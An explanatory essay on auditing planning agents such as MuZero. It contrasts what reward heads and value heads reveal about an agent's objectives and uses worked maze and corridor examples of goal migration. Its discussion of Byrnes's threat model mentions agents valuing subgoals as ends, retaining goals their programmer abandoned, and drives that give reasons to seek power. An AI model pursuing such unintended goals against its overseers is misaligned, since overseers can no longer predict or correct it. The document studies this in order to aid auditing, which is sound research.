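# What inspecting a planning agent's reward module can and cannot show about its objectives

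## How a planning agent turns reward, value and search into a choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. It can represent points in a video game, a win at chess, or the distance covered by a simulated robot. Some agents also learn a model of what their actions lead to. They plan by using the model to simulate several possible futures, scoring each one, and acting on the one that scores best.

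In many of these planning agents, one part of the network only predicts reward. An auditor can look for the agent's objectives there by feeding in situations and noting which ones get a high predicted reward. How much this reveals depends on how strongly that part influences the agent's choices, which also depend on other learned parts. MuZero is one agent that uses all of these parts.

### The parts of MuZero

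*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play three board games and 57 Atari games without being given their rules. Its network consists of three functions.

An encoder turns recent observations into a latent state, an array of numbers that represents the current situation. For Atari, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. A dynamics function takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted immediate reward, which is the output of the reward head. A prediction function takes any latent state, real or simulated, and returns a value and a policy prior. The value, which is the output of the value head, is one number that estimates all future reward from that state on. The policy prior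 is a probability for each available action.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the three functions jointly, only to predict reward, value and policy accurately. The latent state can therefore encode whatever helps those predictions and need not resemble a picture of the game. The reward head has a separate output, but value and policy training also helped shape the latent state it takes as input. An auditor can read the reward head's output but needs other tools to see what in the situation produced it.

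### One decision, from screen to action

When MuZero plays an Atari game, its encoder turns the recent images into a latent state, which becomes the root of a tree of possible futures. The agent then uses Monte Carlo tree search to grow this tree one simulated step at a time. It runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari and 800 in the board games.

Each simulation starts at the root and follows actions down the tree, picking them by a rule that combines an action's average score, its visit count and its probability under the policy prior. When it reaches an action not yet in the tree, the dynamics function computes a new latent state and a predicted reward, and the prediction function computes a value and a set of action probabilities for that state. The simulation stops there instead of playing to the end of the game, because the value head's output stands in for everything later. The search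 then goes back up the path, averages the result into the score of every action along it and adds one to each visit count. These counts and averages are the search statistics.

After the last simulation, the agent samples its real action in proportion to the visit counts at the root. During Atari training, the sampling temperature falls from 1 to 0.25, which makes the agent choose the most visited action increasingly often. The agent carries out the action, receives a new image and starts again with an empty tree.

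### The score of a simulated plan

The number that a simulation sends back up the tree has a simple form, and most planners of this family share it. For a plan of $H$ steps it is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,k-1}\,\hat r_k \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,\hat v(s_H)$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the reward head's prediction for the $k$-th simulated step, $s_H$ is the latent state where the plan ends, and $\hat v(s_H)$ is the value head's estimate for that state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at or just below 1, and when it is below 1, later reward counts for less. $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps the agent simulates before it uses the value head's estimate. In MuZero, $H$ varies between simulations because each one stops at a leaf of the search tree.

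In MuZero's Atari setting, $\gamma$ is 0.997, so discounting barely reduces the value head's contribution over a plan of a few steps. $\gamma^H$ is still about 0.985 after five simulated steps and falls to one half only after about 230.

Suppose an agent is in a maze where the only reward is 1 for opening a chest, which requires a key. The agent compares two three-step plans, one that ends with the key in hand and one that ends in an empty corridor. The reward head correctly predicts zero for all six steps. If the value head outputs 0.94 for the first end state, about 20 steps from the chest, and 0.84 for the second, about 60 steps away, the plans score roughly 0.93 and 0.83. The difference comes entirely from the value head.

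*VPFlow* (2026), which presents a planner for reaching goals, also notes that sparse rewards, which arrive only at the goal, cannot rank plans that fail to reach it within the horizon. Denser rewards can even favor the wrong plan. In *CarlHOI* (2026), a system for humanoid robots moving objects, the planner looks 1.5 seconds ahead and earns reward for progress. Going around a wall initially increases the distance to the goal, so the predicted rewards count against the detour, and an average of five value heads has to compensate.

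Planning further ahead makes the score depend more on the reward head and less on the value head, but it also makes the score depend more on the dynamics function. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026), which uses costs in place of rewards, argues that even a few steps of look-ahead correct much of the error in an imperfect value estimate. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error that longer plans can introduce. A reward model that is accurate at every single step can still score a long plan wrongly because the latent states it receives drift away from the true ones, and the resulting error can grow with the square of the horizon.

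### What training fits each head to

The three heads learn from three different targets, and these differ in how much of them comes from the world.

The reward head has the plainest one. Training fits it to the reward that the environment actually returned at that step.

The value head cannot have so direct a target in a long game, since nobody has yet observed all the future reward. MuZero therefore uses

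$$y_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^{n}\,\nu_{t+n}$$

where each $u$ is an observed reward and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that the agent's own search computed $n$ steps later. Training a value estimate partly on the agent's later estimates is called bootstrapping. In Atari $n$ is 10. If reward came in at a steady rate, the ten observed rewards would make up about 3 per cent of the target and the agent's own estimate the other 97.

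The target is more grounded in real reward than that figure suggests. The later estimate had its own target, which included ten more observed rewards, and so on through the game, so real rewards indirectly affect earlier estimates. This grounding holds only for situations that the agent's recorded experience covers.

Training fits the policy prior to the search's visit counts, not to an observed target, so the prior learns to reproduce in one pass what the search computed in 50 simulations. The counts depend on the reward head, the value head, the dynamics function and the previous version of the prior. Data from the environment reaches the prior only through these counts.

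Chess, Go and shogi give no reward before the end of the game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the reward loss when training MuZero on them. The value head learned from the final result (win, draw or loss), without bootstrapping from the network's own estimates. Someone who inspected the reward head of a chess-playing MuZero would therefore be reading an untrained output, and everything the agent had learned about winning would be elsewhere.

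Including more observed rewards in a value target does not always make it more accurate. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from about two hours of play. With so little experience, the agent has to reuse old recordings, and the rewards in them reflect how an earlier, weaker version of it played. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer observed rewards from older recordings and runs a new search at the cutoff to estimate the value of what follows. The resulting targets rely more on the agent's own estimates, but in one test, on the game Up'n Down, their average error fell from 0.657 to 0.569.

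EfficientZero also changes what the reward head outputs. It is much harder to predict the exact step at which a player will miss the ball than to predict that the player will have missed it by some later step. Ye and colleagues therefore replaced the single-step prediction with a running sum of reward along the simulated path. To find which step produced the reward, an auditor would have to subtract each sum from the next.

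### How other designs divide the work

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) borrows a standard textbook's distinction between decision-time planning, where the agent simulates futures when it chooses an action, and background planning, where it simulates them only during training. MuZero plans at decision time, and Dreamer is the best-known agent that plans in the background.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and then trains two further networks on 16-step rollouts inside that model. One is the critic, which is its value head, and the other is the actor, the policy, which learns to pick actions that lead to high predicted returns. Most of the critic's training signal comes from the reward head's predictions and the critic's own value estimates for later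 states, with a smaller share from recorded rewards. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples actions from the actor without looking ahead. The reward head shaped the actor during training but plays no part in choosing actions, so altering the reward head of a fully trained agent would not change its next action.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, takes the value head, or critic, a step further from observed reward (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The reward head learns from the rewards in a fixed dataset. With the main network frozen, the value head then learns only from the reward head's predictions and its own estimates, so any error in the reward head passes straight into the values.

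TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is closer to MuZero, but it controls bodies, such as simulated dogs and humanoids, whose continuous movements do not suit a tree of separate moves. It samples whole action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus a terminal value, shifts its sampling towards the better ones and repeats. *DepState-JEPA* (2026), a study of visual representations that reuses this method, gives the standard budget as 512 candidate plans of 3 steps, 24 of them from the policy prior, over 6 or more rounds. The value target combines one observed reward with a bootstrapped estimate of everything after it. The prior learns to choose actions that the value head rates highly, whereas MuZero's prior learns to imitate the search.

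| Agent | Target of the reward head | Target of the value head | What picks the real action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | observed reward | 10 observed rewards, then own search value | visit counts of the search |
| MuZero, board games | none | final result of the game | visit counts of the search |
| TD-MPC2 | observed reward | 1 observed reward, then own value | search over short plans |
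| DreamerV3 | observed reward | mainly predicted rewards and own values | the policy alone |
| Dreamer 4 | reward in a fixed dataset | predicted rewards and own values | the policy alone |

These designs are still in use in 2026. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds a MuZero-style agent with the same three predictions and a bootstrapped value target. *MODIP* (2026) scores plans by summed predicted rewards plus a discounted terminal value, the formula given above. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) speeds up TD-MPC2 and tests the result on 103 control tasks. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, a 2026 successor to TD-MPC2 that combines reward prediction, value estimation and planning in one model trained across hundreds of tasks.

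However, not every planning agent has a separate reward head. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) notes that TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, scores the intermediate points of a plan with a reward function separate from its value function. The paper's own off-road planner instead scores every point along the path with a learned value function, so the scoring involves no reward head that an auditor could inspect.

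### Instrumental value and goal migration

In the maze, the value head gave a high number to holding a key, although keys give no reward. This is not an error, because a key has instrumental value: it opens a chest, which does give reward. The truck-control paper states the general case. If the value estimate equals the true optimal value, a planner that looks one step ahead chooses as well as one that looks ahead forever, because the estimate carries all the information from beyond the horizon. A value head that gave high values only to rewarded states would be useless for planning.

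Now suppose that every maze in training had more chests than keys, so each key the agent picked up eventually led to a reward. Two rules then fit the value head's training data equally well: a key is valuable because of the reward from the chest it will open, or a key is valuable in itself. The agent then enters a new maze with one chest, already open, and one key left in a corner. The reward head correctly predicts zero reward for taking the key, since there is nothing left to open. If the value head still ranks "key in hand" above "no key", the planner will send the agent to the corner.

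In the second case, goal migration, the value head ranks states by features that neither the reward head nor the real dynamics justify. The training targets explain why this error could arise in the value head but not in the reward head. Every time the agent picked up a key, the reward head was trained on an observed reward of zero, which is direct evidence that keys themselves give no reward. The value head's targets for the same moments were correctly high, but they did not distinguish the key from the chest behind it.

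Two other faults can produce the same behavior. The value head may be inaccurate, with errors that follow no particular feature, so an auditor needs to see a consistent preference across many situations before calling it migration. The dynamics function may also be wrong. If it predicts a chest behind the next door where there is none, a walk to the key reflects a false expectation about the maze, and the agent may still be after chests. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on three small tasks and found that the learned model grows less accurate the further a course of action departs from what the agent did while collecting its data.

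Whether a value is justified also depends on how the agent will behave later. MuZero's value head estimates the reward the agent will collect through its own future behaviour, which may be far from the best possible. If an agent never learned to use keys, a key is worth nothing to it, and a low value for the key would be correct. Any check on whether a value is legitimate therefore has to state whose later behaviour it assumes.

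### The auditor's question as a prediction task

Answers to "What does the agent want?" are hard to score, but an auditor can check which internal quantity predicts what a trained agent will do in a situation unlike those in its training. A readout here means any quantity that an auditor can inspect. The candidates are the reward head, the value head, the policy prior, the search statistics and the output of a probe, which is a small model trained to extract information from the latent state.

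An auditor can turn each readout into a forecast of the agent's action. For the reward head, the auditor simulates the available plans, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the plan with the highest total. For the value head, the auditor compares the predicted values of the states in which the plans end. The policy prior already ranks the actions. After a few hundred new situations, the auditor can count how often each forecast matched the agent's action.

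Whether the count is informative depends on the choice of situations. In ordinary training mazes, where every key soon opens a chest, the forecasts mostly agree and all do well. They differ clearly only in the maze with the leftover key. Over a long enough plan, the forecast from the reward head is that the agent will be indifferent to the key, while the forecast from a migrated value head is that it will walk to the corner.

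Accuracy alone does not determine which readout is most useful, either. MuZero's visit counts will forecast its choice almost perfectly, since the agent samples its action from them, but they exist only once the search has run in that situation, and they mix the contributions of every other part. An auditor can examine the reward head long before deployment, but several learned steps separate it from the action. A value head that forecasts the agent's choices well may do so because it correctly estimates the instrumental value of states. To distinguish this from migration, the auditor also needs an independent estimate of what those states are worth.

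## Does a correct reward module fix what the agent pursues? Arguments and a derivation

Suppose an auditor has thoroughly tested a reward head, and it outputs the reward the designers intended in every situation, real or simulated. Researchers disagree about whether this determines what the agent will pursue. Some have based safety proposals on the idea that understanding the objective is enough to know what the agent is pursuing. Others hold that a planner's aims lie in its learned value estimate, which can be wrong even when the reward head is correct. Both sides argue mostly from how such agents work rather than from experiments, but their claims can be checked directly using the formula for scoring a plan.

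### The case for yes

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research program for tasks that have no ready-made score, such as answering emails. A reward model learns what a user wants from the user's feedback, and an agent learns to collect the reward that the model assigns. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They argue that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for and can compare that with the user's intentions.

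They support the ambition with a short existence proof. If there is at least one history (a sequence of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as the user would want, then some reward function exists for which every optimal policy produces only such histories. A policy is the agent's whole rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other rule collects more reward. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that falls short of the optimum, as trained agents generally do on hard tasks.

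The case looks stronger for an agent that plans. An agent without a model of the world uses its reward model only in training, whereas MuZero uses its reward head on every simulated step just before it acts. If a plan leads somewhere that the reward head rates badly, the low rating counts against the plan before the agent commits to it.

Leike and colleagues say that one advantage of reward modeling is that researchers can examine the alignment of the reward model and the alignment of the policy separately. This assumes that one can be sound while the other is not, and they do not claim that a good reward model is enough. They also point out that the user only has to judge outcomes, while the agent handles credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later outcome. In a planning agent, the value head does much of this work. An auditor can therefore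 read in the reward model what the agent is meant to achieve, but any mistakes in credit assignment end up in a different part of the network.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a similar division in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an agent made of six modules, one of which computes a cost that the agent tries to keep low. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The module has a hard-wired part, the intrinsic cost, which training doesn't change. It computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a coded rule. The module also has a trainable part, the critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost corresponds to a reward head and the critic to a value head, except that the designers write the intrinsic cost by hand. In slides from April of that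 year, LeCun (2022) notes that the trainable part also implements subgoals. In the maze, holding the key would be a subgoal.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), the position paper that followed in June, explains that the intrinsic cost must be immutable because the agent's behavior might otherwise drift in bad directions. This is close to the auditor's reason for trusting a reward head, since an objective that nothing can alter will be the same next year. The critic, however, has to learn, and the post by Meta AI lists exactly how to train it among the parts of the architecture still to be defined.

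LeCun has kept to the principle since then. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In August 2025, as The Decoder reported, he recommended wiring AI systems so that they can act only to achieve specific goals, within guardrails. His examples of guardrails included empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records his view that major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers build such systems properly. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he warned that it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences.

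LeCun comes closest to addressing the problem of the critic in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He explains that when a value function has overestimated or underestimated a move in a game, the final result has to propagate back to correct the estimate. This correction comes only after the agent has acted on the wrong estimate, and only for the kinds of situation in which it did so. The conversation does not cover the intrinsic cost or guardrails.

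Some recent planners that build on LeCun's ideas have no hard-wired cost. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) studies planners that use his joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict in an abstract encoding instead of in pixels. Such a planner usually scores a plan by the distance between its predicted end state and a goal state in the learned encoding. Because that distance can trap the search in poor solutions, the paper's method trains the encoding so that distance matches a learned estimate of the cost of reaching the goal. The planner then minimizes this estimate. A person still picks the goal, but the planner uses learned parts to measure how close each plan comes to it.

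### Byrnes's reply: the planner pursues what its value estimate favors

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a highly capable future agent built along the lines of MuZero, with a learned world model, a learned value function and a planner. A separate reward calculation supplies the training signal. When the agent plans, the world model predicts what would happen and the value function rates whether that would be desirable. Byrnes concludes that the agent's goals are whatever its value function currently rates highly. Past rewards shaped those ratings, but in his design the agent does not use the reward calculation to evaluate plans.

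In a follow-up post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes divides the agent into a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires whenever reward differs from what the agent expected. Together, the two may count as a reward maximizer. But the planner alone tries to bring about what it currently desires, which is generally not the same as maximizing the reward signal. Those desires may include one for more reward, but Byrnes expects it to compete with others. The editing process has no understanding of the world, so it raises or lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was representing at the time, even if that had nothing to do with the reward.

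Byrnes gives several reasons why the resulting ratings could be wrong. Many value functions fit the same reward history but differ in situations outside it. If an agent loses reward each time someone catches it lying, its history is equally consistent with assigning a low value to lying or to getting caught. The agent can also assign credit to the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she was in love, and later found out she was getting the flu.

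Such errors can also last, because editing stops once the agent predicts its rewards accurately. The first feature that predicts them well enough therefore tends to keep its high rating, even if a better explanation becomes available. In the maze, an agent that has come to value keys for themselves is not corrected as long as a chest follows every key.

Byrnes gives a larger-scale example of goal migration. A programmer who wants climate change solved trains an agent to do what the programmer wants. Training could leave the agent wanting to solve climate change as an end in itself, even after the programmer has changed their mind. Byrnes adds that the human brain does not seem to have a built-in distinction between valuing something as a means and as an end. MuZero's value head also lacks this distinction, since its output does not record why a state is valuable.

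Byrnes later applied this reasoning to LeCun's architecture in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Most of the post is about the intrinsic cost. Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to write one that would make an agent kind or controllable, and that drives such as hunger and curiosity would give it reasons to seek power. If he is right, a correct reward module is hard to write. A shorter passage covers the critic, which has to rate plans unlike anything in its past experience. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it will tend to find any strange plan that the critic wrongly rates as very low in cost.

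### What a value head should match

The threat-model post originally described the problem as a value function that differs from the reward function. Byrnes called the difference inevitable, partly because the two take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever inputs its programmers connect to it, while the value function takes the concepts in the agent's world model, which grow in number as the agent learns.

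A reader objected in the comments that this was the wrong comparison, because nobody wants value to equal reward. Suppose an agent earns reward for being high up, and it is sitting near the top of a slide. Its reward is high at that moment, but the value of its position is low because it will soon be at the bottom. A good value function therefore has to disagree with the reward function here. What designers want, the reader argued, is for the value function to solve the planning problem that the reward function and the world model pose together. That solution satisfies the Bellman equation:

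$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V(s') \,\big]$$

$r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. The value of a state is the largest sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state that any action gives. If the next state is random, $V(s')$ becomes an average over the possible next states. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, exactly one function $V$ satisfies the equation for a given reward function and world model.

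Byrnes accepted the correction and changed his wording, so the post now compares the value function with the sum of rewards. In his reply, he described a range of cases. An agent might put on its shoes because it has simulated the whole trip to the candy store, in which case the rating should agree with the rewards along the simulated path. Or it might put them on because past trips have given "shoes on" a high stored value, and then the rating should equal the reward expected from that point on. The reader answered that an agent able to simulate everything that matters could add up the rewards and would not need a value function.

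The objection defeats one of Byrnes's arguments. The two functions take different inputs, but a perfect value head would differ from the reward head in the same way, so a difference in how they rate a state does not by itself show a fault. His points about ambiguous rewards and mistaken credit still hold, because they explain why a trained value head might differ from $V$.

It also makes the case for yes more exact. A correct reward head and a correct world model determine the correct value of every state, but they don't guarantee that training has produced a value head that outputs those values.

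### A value error acts as a hidden bonus

To see what such a departure does, write the value head's output as the correct value plus an error:

$$\hat v(s) = V(s) + \Phi(s)$$

Assume that the reward head and the dynamics function are both perfect. Substituting the sum into the score of a plan of $H$ steps gives

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,k-1} r_k + \gamma^{H} V(s_H)}_{\text{correct score}} \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,\Phi(s_H)$$

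The first part is the score the plan would get from a perfect value head. The second part, $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$, depends only on the state $s_H$ where the plan ends. The planner therefore chooses as if it received an added reward of that amount for ending there, or a penalty where $\Phi$ is negative. A particular kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding reward terms to guide an agent, would produce the same ranking of plans.

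The formula also gives the exact condition for a changed choice. Suppose plan A is better than plan B, with correct scores $S_A$ and $S_B$ and end states $a$ and $b$. The planner prefers B when

$$\gamma^{H}\,\big[\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)\big] \;>\; S_A - S_B$$

No inspection of the reward head can reveal this bonus. Two agents can have identical encoders, dynamics functions and reward heads, but one has the value head $V$ and the other has $V + \Phi$. Their reward heads output the same numbers for any situation or simulated plan an auditor feeds in, yet the agents may walk in opposite directions. The auditor therefore has to examine the value head too, or watch what the agent does.

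Leike and colleagues' existence proof applies to the agent whose $\Phi$ is zero, provided its search also finds the best plan. The other agent may search just as well, but the problem it solves includes an extra reward. This supports Byrnes's claim, except that MuZero's planner does use predicted rewards when it evaluates a plan, so it pursues a mixture of reward within the horizon and whatever the value head scores highly at the end of it.

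The bonus has no effect if $\Phi$ is equal across all the end states that the agent can reach, because every plan gets the same bonus. Similarly, a value head that overrates every state by 20 points does not change how plans of the same length rank. MuZero's simulations stop at different depths, so the errors do not quite cancel. With a discount factor of 0.997, an error of 20 adds 19.9 to a one-step plan and 19.7 to a five-step plan.

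If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the errors are bounded, lengthening the horizon also shrinks the bonus toward zero, because $\gamma^H$ approaches zero. The horizon may have to be very long, and the dynamics function must be accurate. If $\gamma$ is 1, discounting doesn't reduce the bonus, and the planner can avoid it only by simulating to the end of the task.

We therefore can't infer much about an agent's choices from the average error of its value head, because those choices depend on how much the errors differ between the end states it compares. In the exchange about Byrnes's post, the reader who had raised the objection used a different argument to reach a similar standard, which is that good average accuracy is not enough and a value function should never be catastrophically wrong, or only with very low probability.

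The search makes this stricter. Suppose a planner compares 512 equally good plans, the usual number for TD-MPC2, and the value head's errors at the end states are independent and normally distributed around zero. The planner picks the plan with the largest error in its favor, which will on average be about three standard deviations above zero. Errors at similar end states are rarely independent, so the real effect would usually be smaller. A value head that is unbiased across all plans is still biased upward on the plan the agent adopts, which is the direction Byrnes predicted.

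### The reward head's share of the score

The size of the two parts depends on the discount factor and the horizon. Assume that the agent earns the same reward $r$ at every step forever and that both heads are correct. The total value is $r/(1-\gamma)$, and the first $H$ steps contribute $r(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, so the reward head's share of the score is

$$1 - \gamma^{H}$$

| Discount factor | Planning horizon | Reward head's share | Value head's share |
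|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.997 | 5 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.997 | 50 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 57% | 43% |

These figures are illustrations and not measurements of any agent. The last two rows use a much lower discount factor, which gives the near-term rewards more weight.

When reward is sparse, either the value head or the reward head can supply a plan's entire score. In the maze with the chest, every reward within the horizon was zero, so the whole score came from the value head. If a plan reaches the chest and the task ends there, the whole score comes from the reward head. The same agent can switch from one case to the other within a few steps.

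The reward head can also determine the agent's choice when it contributes only a small share of each plan's score. Suppose two plans end in states that the value head rates at exactly 50, and one of them earns 0.1 more reward on the way. The reward head contributes almost nothing to either score, but the 0.1 difference determines which plan the agent chooses. The shares indicate how much the value head could outweigh the reward head. Whether it does in a given case depends on the differences between plans, as in the condition above.

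### A corridor with a moved coin

In the following example, an agent in a corridor has a correct reward head but goes to the wrong place. Entering the square with the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are zero. During training, the coin was always at the right wall. In the test, the right wall is 8 steps to the agent's right and the coin is 8 steps to its left. The discount factor is 0.9.

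From the training episodes, the value head learned to output $10 \times 0.9^{\,d-1}$ at $d$ steps from the wall, which was correct when the coin lay at the wall. It outputs 10 at the wall itself and 1 at every square to the left of the start. The reward head has learned to respond to the coin and not to the wall, so it correctly predicts 10 for entering the coin's square and 0 for every other step.

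With a horizon of 3, the agent compares walking three steps left with walking three steps right. Neither plan reaches the coin, so all the predicted rewards are zero. The right-hand plan ends 5 steps from the wall, where the value head outputs 6.56, so its score is $0.9^3 \times 6.56$, or 4.78. The left-hand plan scores $0.9^3 \times 1$, or 0.73, so the agent turns right, away from the coin.

With a horizon of 8, the left-hand plan reaches the coin on its last step and scores $0.9^7 \times 10$, or 4.78, all of it from the reward head. The right-hand plan reaches the wall and scores $0.9^8 \times 10$, or 4.30, all of it from the value head, so the agent turns left. Its heads are the same as before, and only the number of simulated steps has changed.

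The table separates each score into its correct part and the hidden bonus. The correct values assume the agent takes the shortest path to the coin from wherever a plan ends. All figures are rounded.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Value head's part | Planner's score | Correct score | Hidden bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps left | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 4.78 | −4.05 |
| 3 steps right | 0 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 2.54 | +2.24 |
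| 8 steps left | 4.78 | 0 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 0 |
| 8 steps right | 0 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 0.89 | +3.42 |

At the shorter horizon, the value head overrates the squares near the wall and underrates those near the coin. Overrating the squares near the wall would only have produced a tie at 4.78, so the agent goes the wrong way because its value head also fails to respond to the coin on the left.

Lengthening the horizon to 8 steps changes the agent's choice because the coin comes within reach of the simulation, so a predicted reward replaces a wrong estimate. The bonus for walking right is actually larger at 8 steps than at 3, because the value head's error grows as the agent nears the wall, and it grows faster than the discount reduces it. At every horizon from 1 to 7, the right-hand plan scores 4.78 and the left-hand plan scores at most 0.9. An auditor who lengthened the horizon from 3 to 7 would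 therefore see no change and could easily conclude that the agent's aim was stable.

The win at 8 steps also depends on what the value head outputs at the wall. Training episodes ended there, so the agent never had to learn the value of standing at the wall with no coin. The figure of 10 is one plausible output. If the value head had continued its pattern for one more square, it would have output 11.1, and the two plans would have tied.

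If the agent plans only 3 steps ahead, it walks to the wall and stays nearby. Plans that end at the wall or next to it score 7.29, against 5.90 for walking three steps back. The reward head correctly predicts zero at every step. If the agent were still learning, each visit would lower its value estimate for the wall. The one-step target for staying there would be zero reward plus $0.9 \times 10$, which is 9, then 8.1, and so on. This is the correction that LeCun describes for games. Once training has ended, the estimate no longer changes.

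Leike and colleagues list the planning horizon among the settings that raise or lower an agent's performance. In the corridor, the horizon determines which goal the agent heads for. Comparing short and long horizons could therefore also help an auditor detect a misplaced value.

### What a fixed cost can still guarantee

The derivation is consistent with part of LeCun's claim about guardrails. Suppose an agent plans 3 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the value head's output is always between 0 and 50. The designers add a penalty of 100 for hitting a person. A collision on the third step then lowers the plan's score by 98 points. The rewards and the value head together can add at most 51.5, so no error in the value head can make that plan score higher than one without a collision.

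This protection needs an upper limit on the value head's output, a dynamics function that predicts the collision, and a search that includes at least one plan that avoids it. Under those conditions, a correct and fixed penalty does control the agent's behavior within its horizon.

The penalty doesn't cover a collision on the fourth step, and only the value head can lower the plan's score for it. The agent replans after every action, so one step later the same collision is within the horizon and the penalty applies. The agent will then avoid the collision if it still can, but an agent driving a heavy truck that needs six steps to stop can't. When a harm takes longer to avoid than the agent plans ahead, preventing it depends on the value head.

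LeCun's examples differ a great deal in the time spans they concern. A rule against running people over often concerns the next few seconds, so a hard-wired cost can enforce much of it. Empathy and subservience to humans concern the long-term effects of an agent's actions, and for these a planner relies mostly on learned estimates unless it can simulate very far ahead.

A fixed module can also receive inputs that change with training. According to passages that Byrnes quotes from the position paper, the intrinsic cost takes in the state of the world that the perception module estimates or the world model predicts. Both of those modules learn. If training changes how they encode a person in the road, the hard-wired formula may no longer respond to people, even though the formula itself is the same. Byrnes raised this problem in a reply to a comment on his post.

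The agent may also act without evaluating the cost. In the LeCun slides of April 2022, the agent plans its actions by search and uses the results to train a policy module. The policy can then either give the search a starting point or choose actions directly. When it chooses directly, nothing checks the action before the agent takes it, as in DreamerV3. The policy reproduces what earlier searches found, including any choices caused by errors in the critic.

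## What reading a reward model reveals, and where the reading misleads

The derivation in the previous section assumed a perfect reward head. Trained reward heads have faults, and an auditor can find many of them by feeding in chosen situations and reading the output. If two states differ only in whether a vase is broken, and both get the same predicted reward, the penalty for breaking things is missing. Other faults add reward where nobody intended any. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a car that learns a reward function by watching human drivers. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the car may learn to reward braking when the indicator is on, although the indicator is never the reason for braking.

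Michaud and colleagues also explain why anyone would read the reward model when the policy is available too. A visitor to a strange city who knows that a friend is heading to the airport can predict that the friend will arrive there, but not which turns the friend will take. The researchers expect policies to grow much more complex as agents improve while objectives stay about as simple as they are, so reading the objective should become relatively easier. The airport prediction works only because the friend wants to get there and knows the way. In a planning agent, both depend on the value head and the search.

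### What saliency maps and hand-made inputs found

Michaud and colleagues gave their reward models an easy task. The models learned directly from the true reward, on recordings of an expert agent, without noisy human judgments. Some models learned from gridworlds (tiny maps of square cells) and others from two Atari games.

The gridworld analysis used gradient saliency, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The Atari analysis blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded the effect on the predicted reward. Both methods map which parts of the image the output depends on. The map suggests a hypothesis about what the model computes, which researchers then test with hand-made inputs.

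In one gridworld, the goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. The correct rule uses the screen before the move to find the goal and the screen after the move to check whether the agent is there. The saliency map showed that the reward model depended almost entirely on the second screen. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in training because the agent hides the block when it stands on it.

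The hand-made inputs confirmed the guess. The model output nearly 1 when the goal was deleted from the map, even though the agent had not reached a goal. It output about 0 instead of 1 when there was a goal in each corner and the agent stood on one. With many goal blocks on the map, it output a large negative number.

This model's outputs closely match the true reward on the ordinary training map, so it would have passed a test on more data of the same kind. Inspecting the model revealed the fault before any agent had acted on it.

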